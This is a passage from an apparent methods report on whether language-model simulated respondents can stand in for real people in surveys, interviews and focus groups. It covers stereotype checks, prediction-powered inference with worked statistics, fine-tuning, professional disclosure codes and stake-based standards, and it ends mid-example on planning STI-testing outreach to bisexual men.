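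The complaints about depth warrant more caution because most of the 19 researchers were skeptical beforehand, and all knew they were interviewing a model. Knowing this changes how people read the responses. In Zhang and colleagues' study, one researcher ignored a surprising theme because "it is AI", though she might have explored it with a human. Only a blind comparison can separate a real lack of depth from readers' expectations.

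### When a party may simulate a focus group

A focus group usually brings six to ten people together to discuss a subject, so that the researcher can watch opinions form and change. Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026), in *Fake Plastic Voters*, propose rules for political parties that want to simulate one, starting with the party's purpose. If the party wants to understand how voters form and justify their views, it needs real people, even when the stakes are low. If it only wants to compare messages or test a plan against different scenarios, whether a simulation is acceptable depends on how serious a mistake would be and how much real data the simulation uses.

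| Purpose | Cost of a mistake | What the party needs |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding voters | Any | A human focus group, with AI only assisting |
| Comparing options | Low, as in internal brainstorming | Simulated voters, with or without real data behind them |
| Comparing options | Moderate and reversible, as in scheduling | Simulated voters based on real data, preferably corrected by real people |
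| Comparing options | High, as in paid advertising | Simulated voters corrected by real people, then live groups or experiments before any decision |

The strict rule for understanding voters rests on evidence that simulated groups agree too easily, drift out of character and lose minority opinions. Novelli and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by a different Zhang and colleagues, in which simulated participants often gave stereotyped views and soon repeated themselves. They also cite Taubenfeld and colleagues' 2024 finding that simulated opponents in political debates drifted toward the model's usual norms instead of arguing like real partisans. In an interview with Karpas, Novelli added that simulation misses silence, embarrassment and the unusual people who change everyone else's mind.

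Novelli and colleagues also say that a party should label simulated findings clearly and never present them as public opinion. One team should commission the simulations and another interpret them, so that factions can't rerun them until they get the result they want. The rules forbid simulating a rival party's voters to design attacks, optimizing messages to discourage people from voting, and refining disinformation.

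The paper argues for these rules, but nobody has tested them on a real campaign, and they can miss errors caused by stereotypes. In the paper's invented example, simulated swing voters show little interest in one of three messages, and the party narrows its options before any real voter hears them. If the message failed because the simulated voters were stereotypes, later live groups would not reveal the mistake. A party could guard against this by testing at least one rejected message in the live groups.

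Comparing messages may also be harder for a model than the rules imply. The polling company Ipsos created AI voters during a British general election. Ipsos' *Marginal Moments* reports that four out of five came to prefer a different party's candidate after reading statements by local candidates. Few campaigns would expect so many real voters to switch, and the result resembles the overreaction to news stories that Bang and colleagues measured. Ipsos recommends its personas mainly for early creative work.

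### Rehearsing, training and sparing people distress

Most researchers who accept simulated interviews want them for preparation. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 17 of the 21 researchers changed their plans after a rehearsal, and together they added 12 questions. One researcher, who was studying why people use AI for some tasks but not others, had planned to recruit only AI users. The software suggested including people who avoid AI, and she widened her study to include people who dislike it. The suggestion was useful whether or not the simulated avoiders were realistic, because she now planned to interview real ones.

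It is less clear that the plans got better. The study had no comparison group that only reread its questions for the same amount of time. In 70 of 168 comparisons, researchers rated their plans as changed in ways that the documents didn't show. A simulated participant that understands every question and answers it fully can also make a bad question look good.

Stereotyped participants create a worse problem, because they can bias the questions a researcher asks real people. Suppose she rehearses an interview with simulated lesbians who keep praising affirming clinics, so she adds the question "How important is it to you that your clinic affirms who you are?" Real lesbians politely say it is quite important, although most of them would rather have talked about the waiting list. The final report then lists affirmation as a main theme, supported by real quotes, and nobody can tell that the theme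 came from a model.

Zhang and colleagues' participants described how this could happen, though the researchers did not test whether it does. One participant expected to go into real interviews "carrying some preset themes". Another feared she would later mistake a simulated theme for one that kept coming up among real people.

As a precaution, researchers can save the original questions before rehearsing, mark every later addition, and ask the added questions only after the open ones. They can also test for the problem by using the original questions in half of the real interviews. If a theme appears only in the other half, it probably came from the rehearsal.

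Using simulated interviews to train interviewers carries less risk, since nobody draws conclusions about a group from a practice session. A beginner in Zhang and colleagues' study learned to listen for words worth following up. An experienced researcher who normally plays the interviewee for her students could watch them while the model played that role. But some of Kapania and colleagues' researchers worried that students would learn bad habits, because they don't have to build trust or notice body language when they interview a model.

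The third argument is that simulation spares people from reliving painful experiences. This argument is strongest when the study isn't about those people. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) needed transcripts to test how well AI sorts interviews from humanitarian crises. Real interviewees had agreed to help with planning aid, not with testing software, so the study used 150 synthetic transcripts, which experienced field researchers reviewed over nine rounds. The paper acknowledges that real interviews contain more dialect, translation problems and emotional complexity, but its conclusions are about software. A study that simulated refugees to find out what refugees have suffered would use invented suffering as evidence, and mistakes on that subject are especially hard to notice.

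### How to judge a transcript

As with a survey, a fair test needs real people's answers to the same questions, given without a chatbot's help. The real interviewees should also match the simulated ones on everything in the persona. Three checks can then catch different faults.

**Members of the group should read the transcripts blind** and mark the passages that sound like an outsider's idea of them, as with shorter written answers. Asking them which interviews are real is not very useful, as the coin-toss result in *AgentDoxx* shows. Researchers should first remove ringing phones, stage directions and other clues to the source, and cut the transcripts to similar lengths. If members mark passages in 15 percent of the real transcripts and 50 percent of the simulated ones, the result is the 35-point gap. The 50 percent alone would mean little, because members disagree about what their group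 is like.

Several readers who differ in age, class and politics should judge each transcript, because one lesbian in Columbus can't speak for all lesbians in Ohio. The reading can also be unpleasant. A researcher in Kapania and colleagues' study found it "creepy and disingenuous" when a model claimed experiences like her own. Researchers should warn readers about this in advance and pay them. The real interviewees must also agree to let these readers see their transcripts, because in a small community a reader may recognize them.

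**Evaluators should count the themes that appear only in human interviews.** People should code the transcripts, because a model could miss the differences this count is meant to measure. In *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (2025), GPT-4o's themes were more general than those of human coders, who picked out specific emotional experiences and tied them to events such as the pandemic. The coders should also build their themes from the transcripts, since a fixed list can make two sets of interviews look alike, as it did with the heart patients.

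Any set of interviews will miss some themes by chance. Ten interviews have about a one-in-three chance of missing a theme that a tenth of the group would raise (0.9¹⁰ = 0.35). Researchers can estimate how many themes will be missed this way by running a second set of human interviews. Suppose ten real interviews produce 20 themes. If ten more real interviews lack 5 of them and ten simulated ones lack 12, the simulation misses 60 percent, compared with 25 percent for real people. Researchers should list the missing themes as well as count them, because a theme that most members raise, like retirement, matters more than one that a single person mentioned. They should also list themes that appear only in the simulation, since these may be stereotypes.

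**Checking for invented experience.** Zhang and colleagues' software flags answers that contradict earlier ones or add personal details the persona doesn't support. A researcher should also look up verifiable details, such as whether a clinic exists or a law had passed by the date in the story, and search for sentences copied from official guidelines. The person a digital twin is modeled on can read the transcript and mark anything that never happened.

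If a persona isn't based on a real person, no one can confirm its stories, so they can't count as real events, however believable they are. Researchers are strongly tempted to forget this. *The Problems of LLM-generated Data in Social Science Research* (Rossi, Harrison and Shklovski, 2024) describes a simulation of social media whose creators explained their results by saying that posts from the other side upset the simulated users. If a simulated bisexual man describes how a doctor insulted him, the researcher may use the story to develop a question for real bisexual men, but quoting it in a report as an example of discrimination would be fabricating evidence.

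## Correcting simulated answers with a small human sample

A researcher who has real answers from even 100 or 200 members of a group can estimate the error in a simulated percentage and subtract it. This also works for averages and differences between groups, and the result has a valid margin of error. In published tests with language models, however, the gain in precision has been small, seldom exceeding the equivalent of 14 extra people for every 100 interviewed. Simulated interviews are harder to correct, because nobody can confirm the stories of an invented person.

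### Trusting a simulation or correcting it

*This human study did not involve human subjects* compares two ways to justify a simulated result. One is to show that a model has matched people before and argue that it will do so again on a related question. For example, a researcher might find that simulated lesbians resemble real ones on ten health questions, then publish the simulated answers to an eleventh that no real lesbian has answered. The other, statistical calibration, requires some real answers to the eleventh question and uses them to correct the simulated ones.

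A researcher who trusts simulated answers because earlier ones matched human answers assumes that the test questions were not in the model's training text and that the model's errors are unrelated to what the researcher is studying. A stereotype is an error that depends on group membership, so in a comparison of groups it violates the second assumption by definition.

High labeling accuracy does little to prevent errors in later analysis. The paper cites a test by Egami and colleagues in which a model labeled 90 percent of cases correctly. A regression using those labels was still off by roughly 30 percent, and its 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time.

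Past matches with human results can also overstate a model's accuracy. When Cui and colleagues used models to rerun 156 published experiments, the models reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects, but they also produced significant effects in up to 83 percent of the cases where people had shown none. On sensitive topics such as race and gender, the share of effects they reproduced fell from 77 to 42 percent.

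A researcher can't show that a model's errors are harmless without the human answers that the simulation was supposed to replace. The paper therefore accepts arguments based on past matches between simulated and human answers for exploratory work, such as deciding which hypotheses to test on people, but not for confirming a finding.

Calibration can correct for any amount of bias in the model if the real and simulated respondents represent the same population, the model was not trained on the real answers used for the correction, and there are enough of those answers to estimate the error. A researcher can then report an average, a group difference or a regression coefficient with a confidence interval.

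Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* that the correction changes only the estimate. The individual simulated answers stay as biased as before, so the correction can't justify quoting a simulated respondent or predicting what a particular person thinks.

### Prediction-powered inference, step by step

The usual method of calibration is called prediction-powered inference. The name dates from 2023, but Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that the basic formula is the same as one that survey statisticians published in the 1970s. It has five steps:

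1. Simulate a large number of group members and average their answers.
2. Put the same question to a random sample of real members.
3. Simulate each of those real people, with the same model, prompt and kinds of facts.
4. Subtract each person's simulated answer from their real one, and average these gaps.
5. Add the average gap to the simulated average from step 1.

If Y is a real answer, f is the simulated answer for a person of that description, N is the number of simulated people in step 1 and n is the number of real people, then

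corrected estimate = average of f over the N simulated people + average of (Y − f) over the n real people.

A model that overstates support by 16 points tends to do so in both parts of the formula. The error raises the first average by 16 points and lowers the second by 16, so it cancels.

When the two sets of people are separate, the variance of the estimate is

Var(f) ÷ N + Var(Y − f) ÷ n.

Simulating more answers shrinks the first term and costs almost nothing. The second term depends on how much the gaps vary from person to person, and only surveying more real people can shrink it. Using the real sample alone gives a variance of Var(Y) ÷ n, so the simulation improves precision only if the gaps vary less than the real answers do.

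Suppose 80 percent of 5,000 simulated members of a group support a policy. In a sample of 200 real members, 62 percent support it, but 78 percent of their simulated versions do. The real and simulated answers differ for 30 percent of these 200 people. On average, the real answers are 16 points lower (62 − 78 = −16), so the corrected estimate is 80 − 16 = 64 percent.

To find its standard error, count support as 1 and opposition as 0. Every gap is then −1, 0 or 1. The average squared gap is 0.30, because 30 percent of the pairs disagree, and the variance of the gaps is 0.30 − 0.16² = 0.2744. The whole formula gives

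(0.8 × 0.2) ÷ 5,000 + 0.2744 ÷ 200 = 0.000032 + 0.001372 = 0.001404.

The standard error is the square root of this, about 3.7 points. For the 200 real people alone, it is √(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 200), or about 3.4 points, so the researcher would have gotten a more precise estimate by ignoring the simulation. With these percentages, the simulation would help only if fewer than about 25 percent of the pairs disagreed.

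### Giving the simulation less weight

A later version of the method avoids this loss by starting from the real average and letting the simulation move it only part of the way:

weighted estimate = real average + λ × (average of f over the N simulated people − average of f over the n real people).

Setting λ to 1 gives the original formula, and setting it to 0 ignores the simulation. The best value is

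λ = Cov(Y, f) ÷ (Var(f) × (1 + n ÷ N)),

where Cov(Y, f), the covariance, measures how closely the real and simulated answers go together. In the example, 55 percent of the 200 people support the policy in both their real and simulated answers. The covariance is 0.55 − 0.62 × 0.78 = 0.0664, and Var(f) among the 200 is 0.78 × 0.22 = 0.1716, so λ is about 0.37. The weighted estimate is 62 + 0.37 × 2 = 62.7 percent, with a standard error of about 3.2 points.

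The effective sample size is the number of real people who would give the same precision without any simulation. Here it is about 223, so the 5,000 simulated people add as much precision as 23 more real ones would. The 95 percent margin of error falls from 6.7 points to 6.4.

Simulating a million people would raise the effective sample size only to 224. The limit comes from r, the correlation between people's real and simulated answers. With a very large simulated sample and the best weighting,

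effective sample size = n ÷ (1 − r²).

In the example, the correlation r is 0.33. If it were 0.5, the 200 people would give an estimate as precise as 267 people would without the simulated answers. If it were 0.7, the equivalent would be 392 people.

Bias doesn't appear in this formula, but lost variety matters a great deal. If every simulated member of the group supported the policy, the simulation would give no information about which real members do. The corrected estimate would be 62 percent with a standard error of 3.4 points, the same as the estimate from the 200 people alone.

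### Why each group needs its own correction

A correction fitted to a whole sample can fix the overall estimate and still leave a stereotype in place. Suppose lesbians make up 5 percent of the women in a survey and straight women make up the other 95 percent. The simulation overestimates support in both groups, but by much more among lesbians.

| Support for the policy | Simulated | After one correction for all women | Real |
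|---|---|---|---|
| Lesbians | 80% | 77.2% | 62% |
| Straight women | 52% | 49.2% | 50% |
| All women | 53.4% | 50.6% | 50.6% |
| Gap between the groups | 28 points | 28 points | 12 points |

The average error across all women is 2.8 points, most of it from straight women because there are so many of them. Subtracting 2.8 points from both groups' figures makes the overall figure right but leaves the figure for lesbians 15 points too high. The gap between the groups stays the same because both figures fall by the same amount.

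Mozer derives this result for experiments that compare two groups. The bias in the estimated difference equals the difference between the groups' average errors, here 18 − 2 = 16 points. Interviewing more people doesn't reduce this bias. A sample of 100,000 women would only give a more exact measurement of the 2.8 points.

Krsteski and colleagues found a similar effect in real data. They estimated how many calories Americans eat in a day, using a model trained on an earlier round of the same survey and a single correction based on 100 people. The error fell in six of the seven groups, including men, where it dropped from 13.9 to 8.7 percent, but it rose from 4.6 to 7.3 percent for women.

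Estimating the error separately for each group fixes this. In the example, subtracting the lesbians' own average error of 18 points gives the correct 62 percent. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) explains that a model's bias does no harm if it is the same for every case, but that the correction should be made within parts of the sample if the bias varies. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) also gives each part its own λ, so a simulation that predicts straight women well and lesbians badly can have a high weight for straight women and a low weight for lesbians.

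Correcting within groups still requires a large enough human sample of each group, which is hard to get for sexual minorities. A model may also predict less accurately within one group than across the whole sample, because some of its overall accuracy comes from predicting differences between groups. Those predictions don't help distinguish one lesbian's answers from another's.

It can also be hard to find the descriptions for step 1, which have to match the real group's mix of ages, regions and other traits. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, took theirs from two years of the American Community Survey, each with more than three million records, but the facts they used did not include sexuality. A researcher studying lesbians would need another large source that records it. Wei and Zhu also warn that the method doesn't correct for people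 missing from the human sample, such as women who don't disclose their sexuality.

### How much precision the correction has added

Krsteski and colleagues tested the correction on the diet question and two opinion questions from Pew Research Center, with 100 real answers to each. They used four small models, now outdated, and four ways of producing the simulated answers. Without correction, the simulated averages missed the real ones by 35 to 86 percent, depending on the method. At full weight (λ = 1), the correction cut the error to between 7 and 19 percent, but the 100 real answers became only as useful as 57 to 68 used alone. With the best weighting, the error fell to between 3 and 5 percent, and the 100 answers became as useful as 101 to 107 on average.

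The 100 people's answers are much of the reason those errors were low. For one of the opinion questions, the best λ averaged 0.05, so the corrected estimate was nearly the same as the human average.

Larger tests have also found small gains. *This human study did not involve human subjects* describes a test in which Broska and colleagues combined 10,000 people's decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated decisions. Wei and Zhu tested GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 on 83 questions from two large American surveys, along with conventional statistical programs trained on people's answers to the same questions in earlier years.

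| Subject | Source of the predictions | Gain in effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | Language model | At most 13% |
| Diet, the best method of Krsteski and colleagues | Language model | 14% |
| 46 health questions, Wei and Zhu | Best language model | 2.6% |
| The same health questions | Conventional program | 12.2% |
| 37 opinion questions, Wei and Zhu | Best language model | 2.8% |
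| The same opinion questions | Conventional program | 7.5% |

The correction works with any source of predictions. Where people have answered the question before, a language model may be a weaker choice than a conventional program trained on their answers. Ku and colleagues found this when predicting individual Taiwanese voters' answers. A conventional program trained on about 960 of the voters was right 58.3 percent of the time, about six points more often than the best language model. On whether Taiwan should move toward independence or unification, the program was right 56.1 percent of the time, while the language models averaged 23.3 percent.

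Language models are more useful when a question is new, because a conventional program must first be trained on real answers to it. In Wei and Zhu's test on self-rated health, GPT-5-mini's predictions correlated with real answers at 0.44. The conventional program reached 0.33 after training on 100 people's answers and needed about 1,000 people's answers to match the language model.

Gains were usually smaller for regression coefficients than for averages. This matters for research on stereotypes because the coefficients in Wei and Zhu's test measured differences between groups, such as women and men, after adjusting for age, education and race.

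Stronger models may predict answers better, but *This human study did not involve human subjects* notes that people's own inconsistency limits how far any prediction can improve. It also asks whether a researcher with enough human answers to measure a model's error might be satisfied with those answers alone. Gaining the equivalent of 23 more interviews could be worth the trouble for a group as hard to recruit as transgender men, but hiring 23 more people would often be simpler when studying the general public.

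### Training a model on survey answers

Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a chosen set of examples. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, used 3,229 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Each example named a group, gave a question and showed what share of the group had chosen each answer. The training minimized

Σ p × log(p ÷ q), summed over the possible answers,

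where p is the real share choosing an answer and q is the model's probability for it. This penalty is large when the model gives a common human answer a very low probability. A model that puts nearly everyone in a group behind one opinion is therefore penalized heavily if the real group is divided.

Suh and colleagues then measured how far the model's distributions were from real ones on topics left out of training. For the largest model, Llama-3-70B, training reduced the distance from 0.138 to 0.094. On the General Social Survey, which a different organization runs, the distance fell from 0.160 to 0.096. Resampling the real respondents gave a distance of about 0.03, the best score a model could be expected to reach, so training closed 40 to 50 percent of the gap. The improvement was consistent across groups of different sizes and also appeared for groups left out of training. None of the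 22 groups in the main tests was defined by sexuality.

The benefit doesn't extend to every kind of question. When Krsteski and colleagues trained models on the same Pew data, the error on the diet question was 181 percent, compared with 88 percent for models given only demographics. Training made little difference on the two opinion questions, where the errors were 45 and 33 percent with it and 48 and 31 percent without it.

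Huang and colleagues used a European questionnaire about personal values to test separately how well training carries over to new countries and to new questions. The table shows how far Qwen3.5-9B's answers were from real ones, where 0 means identical distributions.

| What was new in the test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 0.084 | 0.014 |
| Questions | 0.075 | 0.024 |
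| Countries and questions | 0.078 | 0.038 |
| Questions, after training on only 1,000 people | 0.073 | 0.054 |

Training transferred better to new countries than to new questions. With data from only 1,000 people, it removed about a quarter of the error on new questions. These came from the same questionnaire as the training questions, so a policy question on an unrelated subject would be a harder test.

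Training a model on a very small sample can look successful overall but fail for one group. *Beyond the Mean* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a survey of 1,466 South Koreans who had judged 36 true and false claims about COVID-19. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 74 of these people and simulated the rest. They then checked whether traits such as age and open-mindedness had the same relationship to telling true claims from false ones in the simulated people as in the real ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the trained model scored 0.85 and the best prompt without training scored 0.80, with overlapping margins of error.

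The trained model scored 0.40 among conservatives, 0.73 among liberals and 0.86 among independents. The estimate for conservatives is imprecise (confidence interval 0 to 0.65), but a poor result would not be surprising, because a sample of 74 that matched the survey would include only about 11 conservatives.

*Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) instead trains a model on how answers change from one kind of respondent to another. Choi and colleagues report that this reduces the amount of real data needed by 53 to 69 percent. The approach is promising for correcting stereotypes, because a model that exaggerates the difference between two groups is wrong about how answers change from one to the other.

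### Correcting new questions with answers to old ones

Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, left the models unchanged and adjusted their output. They fitted a regression to pairs of simulated and real percentages, then applied it to questions not used in the fit. If a model often gives 60 percent to answers that only 25 percent of people choose, the regression lowers such figures. Across 15 models and three surveys, the adjusted percentages were closer to the real ones in 95 percent of the combinations tested. The average improvement was 16.3 points on a scale of 0 to 100. One to ten examples, each consisting of one group's answers to one question, were usually enough.

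The regression was fitted to all groups together, and it raised the scores of some groups but lowered those of others. Averaged over five models, the score for Central Africa rose from 69.7 to 81.1, while the score for Australia and New Zealand fell from 85.6 to 82.6. Each group's score is based on only four to six examples. The prompts in this comparison named no group, so the regression adjusted the same simulated answer for every group. Kambhatla and colleagues expect separate regressions for each group to work better but did not test them.

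This kind of adjustment still relies on past matches, because it assumes that the model will make the same kinds of errors on the new question as it did on the old ones. Without real answers to the new question, researchers can't check that assumption, so the adjustment can't provide the valid confidence interval that prediction-powered inference does.

### Dividing the real answers between training and correction

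A researcher can't use the same real answers to train a model and to correct it. If the model has memorized those answers, its simulated answers match them perfectly, so the average gap is zero and the correction does nothing. Choi and colleagues show this with one of their trained models. Real people rated the false claims 2.04 on average, on a scale from 1 to 4, and the model's average was 1.57. A correction based on the 74 people it had trained on raised the estimate only to 1.58.

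The untrained models gave estimates between 1.77 and 2.06, and the same correction moved all of them to 2.11 or 2.12. This brought the worst estimate closer to the real figure but pushed the other three further away. The similar results suggest that the correction mostly replaced the simulated averages with the average of the 74 people, including any chance error in that small sample.

The simplest solution is to divide the real respondents at random, train on one part and correct with the other. Krsteski and colleagues tried several ways of dividing 1,000 people in the diet survey, and using 200 for training and 800 for correction gave the lowest error. Putting more people into training increased precision but also raised the error and made the results less certain. Another option is to repeat the process with the two parts swapped and combine the results, so that every answer is used for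 both training and correction but never to correct a model trained on it.

A study with only 200 real lesbian respondents can spare few of their answers for training. The researcher could train the model on public survey data from other people and keep all 200 women's answers for the correction. The training might raise the correlation between real and simulated answers, and comparing the simulated answers with the women's would still reveal any stereotype that remained.

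## Deciding whether a simulated study can inform policy

In March 2026, the American think tank Heartland Forward published *Topline Results Maternal Health Poll*. It reported 75.7 percent support for covering care after childbirth under Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, and 79.2 percent support for paid maternity leave from employers. The document explained that the start-up Aaru had simulated thousands of people from demographic and behavioral data, so no real person had answered the poll.

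That explanation can easily fail to reach readers. Weatherby and Recht, in *This Is What Will Ruin Public Opinion Polling for Good*, report that the Axios story that cited Aaru's figure on trust in doctors did not at first mention that no people were involved. Axios later added an editor's note and a clarification. Aaru is a substantial company, with a recent valuation of $1 billion according to Silver Bulletin's *ai polls are fake polls*.

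Heartland Forward also reported that support never fell below two-thirds for any of the policies, even in less enthusiastic areas. A faulty simulation would produce the same result, since Smith found that simulated samples can make an answer look nearly universal, so a legislator who reads this as a promise that no district will object could be mistaken. Most people overall may well support the policies. Axios' *Poll* (2026) describes a later national poll for a Heartland Forward project, in which the vast majority of voters backed maternal health proposals regardless of party. If real people answered that poll, it supports the simulation's overall result, but it provides little evidence about any particular district.

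### Where researchers draw the line

Anthis and colleagues made the best-known academic case for the method in a 2025 position paper, *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*. According to *This human study did not involve human subjects*, they drew on 53 studies that compared models with human subjects. They argue that researchers can solve the known problems, and that simulation is already good enough for pilot and exploratory studies. Commercial supporters care more about scale. Research Live's *Data quality key to success of synthetic data, hears conference* quotes a speaker, Phillips, who said the industry can't rely on real respondents alone because they are too few and cost too much. He said simulation would let companies ask far more questions.

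Others would limit simulated respondents to preliminary work. In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) see particularly serious risks in any use beyond clearly labeled pretesting, pilot work and exploration. They wrote as a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), with members from Gallup, Pew, Microsoft and the US Census Bureau. Parts of the industry agree. A Greenbook white paper recommends synthetic data for generating hypotheses and screening material before consumers see it, but not for pricing or high-stakes decisions. In *What is “Synthetic Sample”*, the research agency Verian accepts AI as a supplement to real data but objects to samples with no real respondents.

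A third group objects to replacing people whenever their identity matters to the question. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson drew this conclusion from their misportrayal test, though they left room for exceptions where taking part would harm people. Some pollsters go further. The health-policy organization KFF and Pew Research Center do not use AI to create or model public opinion at all. Courtney Kennedy, who directs Pew's work on methods, says that polls let leaders know what hardships people face and what they want done about them. She accepts that AI may come to imitate people's answers more accurately, but says the point of polling is still to ask them. Allen Porter makes a similar argument to campaign professionals in *Synthetic Voters Aren’t Voters* (2026). He objects to a simulated reaction to last night's debate because no voter gave it, even if it is accurate.

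Evidence could change most of these people's minds. Anthis and colleagues should worry if the faults persist or grow as models improve, and GPT-6.1 Sol's poor results in Bang and colleagues' tests are a small sign of that. Someone who accepts simulations only for pilots should reconsider if a method fixed in advance kept predicting people's answers to new questions across a range of subjects, with errors no larger for minorities than for others. Blind tests by members of a group could answer the identity objection as far as it concerns accuracy. No test result could answer Kennedy's argument, because it doesn't depend on accuracy. That argument is strong against studies meant to give people a say, but weak against those meant only to find confusing questions.

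### Why an ordinary simulation may plan a study better

Cummins (2026) criticizes using simulated participants to plan human studies, a use that nearly everyone accepts. The paper, *Study planning is better served by Monte Carlo simulation than AI-generated participants*, compares two researchers who need to know how many people to recruit for an experiment.

The first researcher writes a Monte Carlo simulation, a program that draws artificial data at random from a formula. She chooses an effect size, a spread of answers and a sample size, generates 10,000 datasets and runs her planned analysis on each. The share of datasets in which the analysis detects the effect is the study's power. She repeats this for every combination she finds plausible, then picks a sample size that gives at least 80 percent power across the plausible effect sizes and spreads.

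The second researcher has a language model answer the questions 10,000 times with different personas. He treats the effect in those answers as an estimate of the human effect and uses it to calculate his sample size.

A researcher who generates more simulated answers reduces only the chance error in his estimate, not the difference between the model's answers and people's. He can't inspect the process that produced the simulated answers, so he can't tell how large that difference is.

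Lost variety shows how expensive this can be. To compare two groups with 80 percent power at the usual 5 percent significance level, a study needs roughly

people per group = 15.7 ÷ d²,

where d is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. Suppose a leaflet raises men's willingness to take a test by 0.2 standard deviations. The study then needs about 390 men per group. If the model gets the difference exactly right but its respondents vary half as much as real men, d comes out at 0.4 and the formula gives about 100. A study of that size would have only a 29 percent chance of detecting the real effect. The first researcher would have tried 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 and seen how much depends on the choice.

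Raising the model's temperature doesn't fix this, as Cummins points out, because the setting has no known relation to how much people differ.

Cummins's objection holds for choosing sample sizes, its intended target, but much less for choosing among designs. Cummins cites a 2026 *Nature* paper by Ashokkumar and colleagues in which models' predictions correlated strongly with the results of 70 national survey experiments but systematically overestimated the effects. Such predictions could help a department decide which three of ten leaflets to test on people. A Monte Carlo simulation can't do that, because it contains only what the researcher put into it. Cummins accepts using models to check whether instructions make sense, find ambiguous questions and help write the Monte Carlo code, as long as the researcher checks the code and its assumptions.

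### What the professional codes require

AAPOR's members amended their code of ethics in June 2026. Under AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), only human beings count as participants or respondents, and researchers should not use words such as "poll" or "survey" for data that AI created. Heartland Forward's title would break that rule today. When researchers release results, they must state:

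- what task the AI performed
- how they generated any simulated responses
- at what step people validated the output, and how
- how many human responses they collected
- if the sample mixes the two, that not all participants were human

Rothschild and colleagues, who proposed much of this, recommend against reporting the number of simulated respondents. Software can generate any number of them, and the count is a poor indicator of quality.

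The other main code comes from the International Chamber of Commerce and ESOMAR, a worldwide market research association. More than 60 associations in over 50 countries recognize it. ICC/ESOMAR (2025) requires researchers to tell clients when they use synthetic data or personas and how much human oversight there was. When they publish, they and their clients must disclose the same information to the public if the technology played "a significant role". This condition leaves more room for judgment than AAPOR's wording. But a client can insist on independent checks of data quality, and a health department buying a simulation should do so.

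Neither code sets a threshold that simulated output must meet. A pollster can satisfy AAPOR's code by disclosing that nobody knows whether the output was validated. Rothschild and colleagues deliberately left the method of validation open because the right one depends on the task and will change as models change.

National statistics offices have published guidance on synthetic data, but in official statistics the term has a second meaning. Turner, Stoel and de Wolf (2026), in *Synthetic Data Terminology in Official Statistics*, trace this meaning to a 1993 proposal for releasing data to the public more safely. An office with confidential records could publish artificial ones that resemble them, and check them against the originals. Rossi and colleagues explain that this check is difficult for a language model because researchers usually can't see its training data. A consultancy that cites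 official support for "synthetic data" may therefore be citing support for these artificial records rather than for simulated respondents.

Two general principles from the UK Statistics Authority still apply to simulated studies. *Synthetic Data and Ethics* treats the intended use as a primary factor in how to construct the data, and *Transparency* asks researchers to explain the limitations in a form that suits each audience.

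### A standard that rises with the stakes

Rothschild and colleagues rank uses of AI partly by whether people can inspect the result. People can spot a bad draft question by reading it, but they can't tell that a simulated percentage is 20 points too high just by looking at it. Standards should be stricter when mistakes are harder to notice and undo.

| Use of the simulation | Checks | Who does them | Result that should stop it |
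|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting questions | Run the questionnaire on simulated respondents, then try it on five to ten real people, some of them from the group | The survey team | Real people misread questions that the simulated ones answered smoothly |
| Forming hypotheses | Vary the prompt and the model, remove the identity, and write down the human study that will test each hypothesis | The research team, with a member of the group reading the list | The difference between groups changes direction, or there's no money for the human study |
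| Estimating a group's views | Put the same question to real members, correct the estimate within the group, compare the variety of answers, and have members read any free text blind | A statistician who didn't build the simulation, and paid readers from the group | There are no real answers, or the corrected margin of error is no smaller than the real answers give alone |
| Allocating money or rights | Repeat the whole analysis without the simulated answers, and take the plan to the people it affects | An outside reviewer, and representatives of the group who can object before the decision | The decision changes when the simulated answers are left out |

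In the second row, a simulated difference can be a reason to add a question or a group to the human study, but should never be a reason to remove one. Rothschild and colleagues suggest that simulated respondents may help show which parts of the population need a larger human sample, which is useful for deciding whom to add. But Chen and colleagues' simulations often picked the wrong group to target, so a department that dropped groups based on simulations would drop some that it needs.

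Hypotheses about causes deserve more suspicion than hypotheses about averages. Porter notes that in Bisbee and colleagues' test, 48 percent of the relationships estimated from simulated answers differed significantly from those estimated from human answers, and nearly a third of the ones that differed pointed in the opposite direction. The test is easy to repeat on any newer model.

Buying a second simulation can't replace any of these checks. 50+1, which averages polls, explains that averaging works because different pollsters make partly different mistakes, and that synthetic results don't have the same kind of error. Models trained on much the same text may share a stereotype, so three vendors could agree and all be wrong. A buyer also can't assume that a well-known model has met a minimum standard. In a 2025 test by Neumann and colleagues, included in the annotated list of studies *synthetic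 respondents*, no model passed every check for minimum reliability.

The last row excludes corrected estimates from spending decisions even when they are valid, mostly because so little is lost by leaving them out. The largest published gain was equivalent to about 14 percent more interviews, which narrows the margin of error by about 6 percent. A decision that depends on so small an improvement was too close to call anyway. Simulated people also can't dispute a survey's findings about them or complain at a hearing, as real people can.

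### Planning outreach to bisexual men

Suppose a city health department has $300,000 to get more bisexual men tested for sexually transmitted infections. It can provide tests at LGBTQ venues, such as bars and community centers, or at pharmacies. A consultancy offers to simulate 5,000 bisexual men by Friday. The numbers in this example are invented.

The department first has to define the group it wants to study. It defines the group by behavior, as men who have had both male and female partners in the past year, whatever they call themselves. The consultancy's personas all begin "You are a bisexual man", which leaves out men who think of themselves as straight, so the department has the personas rewritten.

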